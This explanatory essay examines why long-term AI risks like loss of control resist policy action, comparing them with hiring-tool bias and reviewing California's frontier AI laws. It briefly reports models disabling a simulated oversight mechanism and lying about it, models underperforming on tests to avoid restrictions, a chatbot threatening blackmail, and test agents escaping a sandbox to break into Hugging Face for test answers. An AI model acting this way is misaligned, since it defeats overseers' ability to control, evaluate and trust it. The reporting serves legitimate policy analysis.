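# Why long-term AI risks are hard to act on through policy, and the case for practising on nearer problems first

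## What counts as a long-term AI risk, and how policy deals with risk

A long-term AI risk is a possible large harm from AI systems more capable than today's, whose timing, likelihood and form are uncertain. The best-known example is that people might lose control of a very capable system. Governments have plenty of experience with dangerous products and practices, but most of it comes from harms that had already happened, and this makes long-term AI risks hard to act on. One proposed response is to start with nearer problems, meaning harms from AI that are already happening or are close and concrete enough to document and regulate. The practice argument is that governing these would build the skills, institutions and precedents needed for the later risks. Its strength depends partly on how much the two kinds of problem differ.

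### A biased hiring tool and a system nobody can stop

Researchers can measure whether software that screens job applications favours some groups over others. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen language models pairs of fictitious candidates for real US job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education and work history but different names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. The model decided whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. That is a gap of 2.12 percentage points, somewhat larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found at 108 large American firms. Of the thirteen newer models, nine favoured the Black-named candidates, by up to three points, and four showed no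 clear gap. So even a harm that researchers can measure this precisely can change quickly, and a rule written to correct the bias of 2023 would have addressed the wrong problem a year later.

People who believe hiring software has discriminated against them also have a company they can sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal case begun in 2023, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, sex, age and disability. Workday calls the allegations false. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge mostly refused to throw out recent additions to the claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that by November more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim and Workday was asking the court to break up that group. The plaintiffs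 have not proved their case, but they have a court to hear it, a defendant, a statute and many records to argue over.

Loss of control offers none of these. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, defines it as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, AI systems would need both the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use it, and people would have to deploy them where they can do damage. Some of this behaviour has appeared in laboratory experiments, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then given a false account of what they did. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome. Others think AI will never acquire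 the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch the behaviour in time.

The evidence for loss of control is thin. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of properties that could contribute to it, such as strategic deception and self-replication. They rated the overall case "weakly plausible". This grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Experts also disagree about what counts as loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". On its face, that would include a model that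 a company could not switch off for an afternoon, which the definition Bengio and colleagues use would exclude.

### Five questions under one label

It is tempting to call the hiring tool near-term and loss of control long-term, and to leave it there. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went through how researchers used the two words and found several separate questions mixed together:

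- When does the problem arise?
- What AI capabilities does it involve?
- How well do people understand it?
- How grave is it, and how many people does it affect?
- How long do its effects last?

They then proposed four scales, capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity, and stressed that an issue can fall anywhere along each. The hiring tool and loss of control lie near opposite ends of most of these scales, which is why the simple label seems to work. But the label is imprecise even here, because bias in today's software could entrench inequality for a very long time, giving a near-term technology long-term consequences.

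People have talked past each other because they mixed up these questions. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important it was to work on the problem in advance, and how tractable it would be.

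Several terms in the debate describe how capable an AI is or how grave a risk is. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary now. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or damage on a national or global scale, and laws that use the term set their own thresholds. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and such a loss could happen even if everybody survived.

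None of these terms specifies a date, and "long-term" should not suggest a distant one. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that AI agents could reliably finish coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By December the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had already reported early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are "an imminent concern".

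### Three cases that do not fit

AI-assisted cyberattacks are a nearer problem. Bengio and colleagues summarise AI companies' own security analyses, which indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in real operations. Nobody knows how severe these attacks could become. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* urges continuous monitoring of models with top-level hacking ability, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, because they might power agents that conduct attacks on their own. The loss-of-control literature also discusses hacking ability, since a system that could attack computer networks would be better placed to resist people trying to regain control of it. A government that works on AI hacking is therefore addressing both a present crime problem and one part of an existential risk.

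Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, appear among the near-term issues in the literature that Prunkl and Whittlestone surveyed. The label fits the capabilities involved, because such weapons don't require anything like AGI, but it doesn't always fit the severity of the risk. A few of these weapons under tight rules would be a matter for the laws of war, while large numbers in a crisis between nuclear powers could be a catastrophic risk. The survey also lists international security and race dynamics as long-term issues, so an arms race in autonomous weapons belongs on both lists.

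The gradual concentration of power is the hardest of the three to classify as near-term or long-term. The worry is that wealth and political influence will collect in the few companies or states that control AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that writers came to count power relations as a long-term issue because the consequences would last, even if they began early. But in 2023 the law professor Ryan Calo rejected talk of extinction and argued that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by speeding up inequality and other trends already under way. People on opposite sides of the debate therefore have much the same worry, but some call it long-term and others call it near-term. The concentration of power might need no technical breakthrough, and it would not happen on any particular day. If it became permanent, it could also meet the definition of an existential risk without killing anyone.

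### How researchers came to be seen as two camps

People nonetheless talk about two camps, usually called "AI safety" and "AI ethics". Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety side to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about superintelligence as a threat to human survival, and to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned such worries into a technical research programme. The ethics side grew out of applied ethics and the social study of technology. Its researchers study whom existing systems harm and who is responsible for that harm.

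People who worry about short-term AI issues and those who worry about long-term ones were already wary of each other a decade ago. Baum (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that both groups would struggle as long as the field built AI for its own sake. He later called them "presentists" and "futurists".

The dispute over long-term AI risk became public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. The Center for AI Safety followed with a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sætra and Danaher (2023) collected the replies in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called existential risk a "fantasy" that distracts from real issues, and suspected the signatories of wanting to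 interfere with regulation. The linguist Emily Bender said that people worried about extinction were "not natural allies" of those working on present harms. Some of the hostility was about motives more than evidence, and new measurements of risk won't resolve that part.

The depth of the split is less clear than the rhetoric suggests. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their vocabulary and mapped who had written with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp, and about 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two camps. But they also classed 51 per cent of those authors as mixed, because their work matched both vocabularies. Researchers evidently cross between topics more often than the 83.1 per cent figure suggests.

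Institutions have also diverged in which risks they focus on. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. By contrast, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argue against organising policy around AGI, though they insist that they take long-term risks seriously too.

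### What a government can do about a risk

Risk managers usually describe a risk by the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. Sætra and Danaher tentatively rate bias as very likely but less severe, and runaway AI as unlikely but extremely severe. A company facing either risk has four standard choices: tolerate it, treat it, transfer it to someone else, or stop the activity that causes it. A society can't transfer much of its risk, and its government instead has a fairly short list of tools for dealing with it.

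| Tool | What the government does | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Require information | Makes firms disclose facts, register systems or report incidents | Firms it can name, and something definite to report |
| Set standards | Fixes a required level of performance or care, often with audits | An agreed measure, and auditors who are competent and independent |
| Assign liability | Lets injured people claim compensation | An injury, and a cause traceable to a defendant able to pay |
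| License | Forbids an activity without prior approval | A capable agency, clear criteria, and tests that predict danger |
| Ban | Forbids an activity altogether | A workable definition, and a way to detect breaches |
| Fund | Pays for research, testing or defences | Money, and people able to judge the results |
| Negotiate | Agrees limits with other states or with companies | Parties whose consent matters, and a way to check on them |

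Most of the policy tools on the list require a measurable harm, an actor the government can identify, and a means of enforcement. Funding requires the least, since a government can pay for research into a danger before anyone has shown that it is real.

Hiring software ought to satisfy all of these conditions easily, but it often does not, and measurement is one example. American employers have long used a rule of thumb of hiring from protected groups at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for the majority. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) points out that when software applies this rule strictly, it may resemble a quota, which anti-discrimination law disfavours. Privacy rules can also prevent auditors from getting the demographic data they need to test for bias.

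The parties also dispute who made the decisions the plaintiffs complain of. Workday says that it is a vendor and made none of them, and that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, each with its own settings. Many applicants never learn that software screened them, which may be one reason there have been so few lawsuits.

Enforcement has been the weakest part. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. In December 2025 the state comptroller examined the city's enforcement of that law and called it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Legislators are still adding rules. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 requires employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions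 and prohibits discriminatory uses (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

For loss of control, finding the actor may be easier, but drawing the legal boundary is harder. Bengio and colleagues counted only twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks for frontier models in 2025, few enough for a regulator to contact each one. But Guha and colleagues warn that if a law defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, a developer can build several models below the threshold and combine their outputs, while a small but dangerous model is not covered at all. Licensing would also require tests that predict danger before release, and an agency with staff who understand them. When Guha and colleagues wrote, fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States were going into government. The US government has in any case moved away from licensing. A June 2026 executive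 order, described in a Hoover Institution paper, invites companies to share models with federal evaluators voluntarily and rules out any reading of the order as authority for mandatory licensing.

Liability is the tool least suited to loss of control, at least as compensation, because it pays people after the harm, and in severe scenarios nobody may be able to collect. Lawmakers have begun with information rules, which are less demanding. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers should identify and report, and that the EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to assess and mitigate it. Sometimes the better tool has little to do with AI. Guha and colleagues suggest that governments worried about AI-designed bioweapons might do more by tightening regulation of the laboratories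 that could make them.

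## Why long-term AI risks are hard to act on through policy

A government that wanted to use any of these tools against loss of control would have to know what to require and have enough political support to require it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, treats these as separate conditions, knowledge and control. Climate change shows that knowledge does not guarantee control. Scientists have known its basic mechanism for more than a century, but interests opposed to limits on emissions have kept up a public dispute over whether climate change is real.

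Nobody can say with confidence how likely a long-term AI catastrophe is or which rules would prevent one. An official who acted anyway could expect little credit.

### No past cases and little feedback

Researchers can count how often a hiring tool favours one group over another, but there have been no cases of lost control over AI to count, at least in the severe sense that Bengio and colleagues use.

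A short record without catastrophes is also weak evidence that a technology is safe. Suppose a hazardous technology has the same probability of catastrophe, p, each year. The chance of ten clean years is (1 − p)^10, which falls below 5 per cent only if p is above about 26 per cent. By the usual statistical standard, ten clean years therefore rule out only annual risks larger than that. Ruling out an annual risk of 1 per cent would take about 300 clean years. For AI the evidence is weaker still, because developers replace their systems every few months and an old model's record may not apply to a new one.

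Other dangerous industries have partly solved this problem by learning from small failures. Airlines and nuclear operators track faults that hurt nobody, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes their good safety records partly to this experience and to layers of backup equipment. AI has small failures too, such as when an early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and ruin them. Engineers know how a stuck valve can lead to a meltdown, but Bengio and colleagues think it is unclear whether episodes like the chatbot's threats foreshadow anything worse.

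Feedback on safety measures is poor for much the same reason. If a rule cut the annual probability of losing control from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the most likely result with or without the rule would be that nothing happened. Regulators therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, chiefly the tests that companies run before releasing a model, which have become less trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions. A reassuring result could therefore mean that a model is safe, or that it has become better at recognising tests.

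AI developers hold much of the remaining evidence. They know what data they used and what went wrong during training, and they keep much of this private, sometimes for legitimate commercial or security reasons. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work because building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Experts who disagree about almost everything

When records are missing, governments usually ask experts. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered one wording of the question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, so some must have given figures well above the median.

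The organisers of a public event on the subject at Harvard later asked their audience a similar question, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent. The audience had chosen to attend, and the wording differed slightly, so the answers are little help in estimating the risk. But they show how much an official's impression could depend on whom the official asks.

Even famous AI researchers disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects estimates ranging from zero for Yann LeCun, through about 50 per cent for Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100 per cent for Roman Yampolskiy. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts to find out why they disagree. Many knew little about the basic concepts of AI safety, and those who knew least were also the least worried.

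Sceptics may doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe because they have read less about the risks, but people who already fear a catastrophe are also more likely to read about them. The correlation between reading and concern can't separate these two explanations. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement about loss of control to different expectations about future systems and how people will use them. More data on today's models can only partly narrow these differences.

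### What the disagreement does to a budget

These differences matter a lot when a government estimates what prevention is worth. The standard method multiplies the size of a possible loss by its probability, then discounts the result, counting a future loss as smaller than the same loss today. The present expected cost of a loss L that has probability p and would occur in t years is p × L ÷ (1 + r)^t, where r is the annual discount rate.

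A 1 per cent chance of a $10 trillion loss 30 years from now means an expected loss of $100 billion before discounting.

| Discount rate | Present expected cost if the probability is 1% | Present expected cost if the probability is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $55 billion | $550 million |
| 3% | $41 billion | $410 million |
| 7% | $13 billion | $130 million |

Raising the discount rate from 2 per cent to 7 per cent cuts the estimated cost by a factor of about four, while using the lower of the two probabilities instead of the higher cuts it by a factor of a hundred. To get that larger reduction from discounting alone, a government would have to raise its rate from 2 per cent to about 19 per cent.

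Suppose that a research programme costs $1 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk. If the probability is 1 per cent, the programme is worth between $1.3 billion and $5.5 billion, depending on which of the three discount rates is used. If the probability is 0.01 per cent, it is worth at most $55 million. Two officials who agree on how to value the future could therefore reach opposite decisions if they disagree about the probability, and there is no record of past cases to show which of them is right. They would also have to guess how much of the risk the programme would remove, since nobody can measure it.

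The choice of discount rate matters more for losses further in the future. For a loss about a century away, choosing an annual rate of 2 rather than 7 per cent changes the present value as much as a hundredfold difference in probability would. But many people who worry about AI expect the danger within a decade or two, and for a loss ten years away the same choice changes the present value by a factor of only 1.6.

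A dollar figure is also a poor way to describe human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* focuses instead on the probability of catastrophe that a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth. This avoids putting a price on extinction, but the planner would still need to estimate the real probability to compare it with the acceptable one.

### Few agreed goals

Even people who think the risk is large often disagree about what to do. Luke Muehlhauser led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that had supported such work since about 2015. By 2021 he had spent hundreds of hours discussing "intermediate goals" with other experienced people in the field. These are changes that a funder or government could bring about fairly soon and would improve the eventual outcome. He found very little agreement on which goals would do more good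 than harm. Specialists disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would make a catastrophe less likely, and he thought there might be less consensus than a few years before.

Open Philanthropy struggled to find enough promising projects for the money it wanted to give, partly because few people worked on the subject and partly because it didn't know which goals to fund. Muehlhauser had the impression that people working on pandemics had found it easier to agree on a strategy.

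A reader who had helped governments make long-term decisions was surprised and replied that good goals had been fairly easy to find. One was that people with influence over AI should be well equipped to make good decisions if a critical period came. The reader used this goal to derive specific policies, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI software. Muehlhauser answered that there was no consensus even on such goals, although some of the critics thought them unimportant rather than harmful.

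The two were partly talking about different things. People with opposite views on slowing AI down can both want competent officials, because each side expects competent officials to agree with it. Agreement gets harder as a goal becomes specific enough to write into law. But modest goals like competence still have some value, and they are close to what practising on nearer problems is meant to achieve.

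### Why people talk about bias

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a Twitter thread that people talk so much about nearer problems like bias because these are "at least somewhat tractable", since people can measure, assess and audit them (Clark, 2022). He thought many long-term problems go undiscussed "because no one has a clue what to do about them".

He also said that numbers were one of the best ways to persuade people in policy, and that he spent about 30 per cent of his life turning data from research papers into graphs. In his account, people stopped paying attention to arguments that rested on qualitative judgement. If he is right, problems that are easy to quantify have an advantage in policy debates, whether or not they are the most important.

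In the same thread, however, Clark complained that policymakers were assuming they had tools that did not exist, such as an accurate way to measure a system's fairness. He said they were writing rules that no available technology could enforce. New York's trouble with its hiring law fits this complaint better than it fits his first remark. So bias may have its place in policy partly because policymakers believe it is easy to measure.

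His remark about silence is also dated. He made it a year before the public dispute of 2023, and California and the EU have since written loss of control into their rules. Bengio and colleagues report that most leading developers now test new models for abilities relevant to loss of control. These tests give officials numbers they can graph, but a score for autonomous planning is still far from an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

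### Too early, then too late

Evidence about long-term AI risks is thin, but waiting for more could make the technology harder to control. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young and people could still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (both quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

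Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later the damage was obvious, but so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them as well. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that politics also delays change, because people come to depend on a successful technology for their income and will defend it.

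Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. If governments act early, they may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. The dilemma is worse because the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law takes years to write and carry out. Legal scholars call this mismatch the "pacing problem", and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies the idea to AI. For example, some rules are based on the computing power used to train a model, but developers have since found ways to improve a model's results by using more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold does not capture.

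AI is also already becoming entrenched. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. A few models supported applications in healthcare, finance and education, so withdrawing or repairing a faulty one could disrupt all of these at once. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall them.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge thought the problem could be overcome. His remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that a government cannot decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how serious its mistakes could be. Collingridge had said that such prediction was impossible. Croy's answer is that prediction comes in degrees. Nobody in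 1990 could have foreseen all the effects of electric cars, but people could forecast them far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast the effects of petrol cars.

Mistakes in some AI decisions are easier to correct than in others. A legislature can give a reporting rule an expiry date and revise it after two years, but a company that releases dangerous model weights can't take them back. Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

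Still, the history of other technologies gives some grounds for hope. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks better than Collingridge's dilemma suggests they would. Nuclear power is the most striking case, because Collingridge thought it the clearest example of his dilemma. Engineers could not calculate the probability of a meltdown very accurately, but the danger was concentrated in a small number of plants with competent operators, and almost everybody accepted the need for strict controls. Regulators could therefore require several layers of protection without settling every argument about the risk.

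Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in one of these respects, since only a few companies build the most capable models. But unlike nuclear power, it lacks general agreement that the danger is real. The article also classes AI as hard to regulate because the name covers so many different activities. A law about all "AI" is likely to cover harmless products and miss dangerous ones. A law about a dozen frontier developers has a better chance of working, though it would still need a majority to pass.

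### Costs for the official who acts

Clark (2025), in *Eschatological AI Policy; Virology weapon test; $50m for distributed training*, explains why that majority is hard to find by asking readers to imagine a senior policymaker's morning. There is a war in Europe, prices may rise sharply, the United States and China seem to be heading for a collision, and seventeen groups are planning attacks on the public. Then an earnest young person with a PhD says that "something akin to god" is coming in two years and that everyone will die unless the policymaker deals with it now. Clark calls this kind of work "eschatological", which in theology means concerned with the end of the world. He thinks people who do it often fail to see how crazy they sound.

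The official in Clark's story has to learn about AI before acting, and must take the time from other work, such as helping constituents with medical problems. The experts contradict one another. Some call current AI worthless hype, some call it important and want the government to leave it alone, and others think it will probably kill everybody.

Every measure available to an official creates opponents. Export controls cost a large industry money and raise tensions with other countries. A new safety institute competes with other deserving causes for staff or funds. If the official tries to negotiate voluntary commitments, the companies will send a larger team that knows more about the technology, and critics will later say that industry has captured the government. Passing legislation uses up political favours, and opponents will spend years looking for faults in its results.

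This is an essay, not a study, and its author helps run a company that many of these measures would regulate. But his account of the costs is specific enough to check against experience, and one part of it has support elsewhere. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a typical pattern in which an innovation's benefits are concrete, immediate and go to particular people, while its harms are delayed and spread across everyone. AI companies, their investors and their customers know what they would lose from a strict rule. The possible victims of a future catastrophe include nearly everybody, but few of them think of themselves as victims or have any reason to organise.

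Nearer problems often produce an organised group, such as the job applicants suing Workday, each of whom can describe a grievance to a legislator. Long-term AI risks have advocates too, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, but they mostly represent people who are worried rather than people who have suffered a loss.

In the end of Clark's story, the official does everything right and averts or delays a catastrophe. Most people had never heard of the danger, and only a minority of the people who knew about it believed in it. Nobody can tell whether the measures were any good. When the official goes back to the young researcher to ask, the researcher says that they were the minimum and that the danger has grown since.

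### Whether voters reward prevention

Political scientists have studied the same problem in natural disasters, where the benefits of prevention are easier to estimate. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared US presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending across 3,141 counties. They separated relief, mostly payments to people after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood protection and training for firefighters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. On average they did not respond to preparedness spending, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of future damage.

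Short terms of office seem to be only part of the explanation. A loss 30 years away would fall more than seven four-year American presidential terms later, but in Healy and Malhotra's estimate, voters gave no reward even though over $7 of the $15 came back within a single election cycle. Their other explanations depend less on timing. A relief payment arrives as a cheque for a particular household, while a flood defence protects a whole area and rarely makes the news. Voters also can't see the damage it prevents.

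These results don't prove that voters dislike prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a survey of 2,932 American adults in which 69 per cent put prevention ahead of relief when they had to choose, and 20 per cent did the opposite. Respondents also judged imaginary governors, some of whom had raised spending on prevention or relief by increasing taxes and cutting other programmes. Governors gained 3.3 times as much support from spending more on prevention as from spending more on relief.

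People may answer surveys more responsibly than they vote, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found eleven disaster-preparedness proposals that state legislatures put to voters in general elections between 1990 and 2022. Nine passed, a slightly higher share than for all proposals referred by legislatures. The sample is small, and some of the votes followed a disaster, when voters are most willing to support prevention.

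Both studies could be right. Gilens and colleagues told their respondents exactly what each governor had done, and a ballot paper also describes the measure. In an ordinary election, few voters know how much the president has spent on flood protection. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief, which would discourage politicians from advertising preventive work. On this reading, preventive work lacks publicity, and a politician who provided it might gain votes.

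The disaster studies suggest that prevention can be popular when people understand both the danger and the remedy. Long-term AI risks do not yet meet that condition, and it would be harder to meet for loss of control than for floods. Voters have seen floods on television and can look at a new flood wall, and the next big storm will show whether it holds. A safety test at an AI company has no such visible result, and voters have no earlier catastrophe from which to judge what they have avoided.

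### Waiting for a window

Policy often changes very little for years and then a great deal in a few months. Political scientists who study how issues reach the top of the agenda would therefore be cautious about concluding from these difficulties that governments will never do much.

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon distinguished three processes in policymaking that run mostly independently. Problems rise and fall in public attention, specialists work out proposals, and politics changes through elections and shifts in public mood. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to join all three. Some windows are predictable, such as the renewal of an expiring law, while others follow a shock. Windows usually close quickly, so a proposal begun after the shock may come too late.

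Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones made a related argument in 1993. They argued that governments can attend to only a few issues at once. A small circle of officials, legislators and companies usually manages each of the other issues, and policy changes slowly. If an issue's public image changes, other politicians, courts and agencies take it up, and the old arrangement can collapse. They called this pattern "punctuated equilibrium", a term borrowed from evolutionary biology. American nuclear power was one of their main cases. The Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated the industry for decades, but public opposition grew, and in 1974 Congress voted to abolish the commission.

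People who worry about AI have picked up the same idea. In *Difficulties of Eschatological policy making*, an online discussion of Clark's essay, Noosphere89 (2025) expects large job losses to be the shock that finally produces a response, and wants AI safety advocates to have credible proposals ready by then. Another participant recalled that in the Covid-19 pandemic, staying at home went from sounding crazy to being the default in about two weeks. These are only opinions, but the pandemic is a fair example of how quickly a government can change its view of what is possible.

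However, a shock tends to open a policy window for the problem that people have just seen. After mass redundancies, voters would probably want unemployment benefits, retraining or limits on automation. They would have no particular reason to ask for tests of whether a model can evade human control, unless someone had already connected that risk to the job losses. The participants in that discussion also worried that the issue would become partisan, with one party's supporters losing their jobs first while the other's gained for a while. For the worst outcomes, the shock might be the catastrophe itself, and the window would then open too late to help.

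Theories of this kind explain changes afterwards better than they predict when changes will come. But they do mean that years of inaction are weak evidence that nothing will happen next year. Change does not always require a disaster, since California's law and the EU's code both came before any AI catastrophe.

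## Laws and agreements that address catastrophic AI risk directly

A direct policy is a law, rule or agreement whose stated aim is to reduce a catastrophic or existential risk. Despite the obstacles, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed such laws since 2024. But lawmakers have found it much easier to make companies describe their precautions than to require particular ones.

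### The bill that California's governor vetoed

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the text. The bill would have applied mainly to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If the risk of such harm was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model or used it for much beyond training and testing.

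The bill also required a yearly outside audit and created a state Board of Frontier Models. The attorney general could seek damages and, for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. For the cheapest models above the main threshold, the maximum penalties were about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

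Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public false confidence if smaller ones proved as dangerous. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, and pointed to more than a dozen bills he had just signed on "specific, known risks".

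### What SB 53 requires

Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes Wiener's next bill, SB 53, as an attempt to write those recommendations into law. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

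The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
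- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

The law keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these companies must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, how it responds to the results, and how it protects its unreleased models from theft. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident",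 or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

SB 53 requires large developers to write their own frameworks and follow them, but it does not forbid any company from releasing a dangerous model. A developer can change a framework it finds inconvenient, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

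Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 do not fully explain why he signed SB 53. He had criticised SB 1047 for focusing on the largest models, but SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test that narrows its main duties further. The threshold may have mattered less to him once the duties were lighter. SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, its compulsory audits and its large penalties. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened SB 53.

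### The first serious test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and datasets. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The agents reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. This was a failure of control outside a laboratory, though far from the irreversible kind that worries people most, because OpenAI later regained control.

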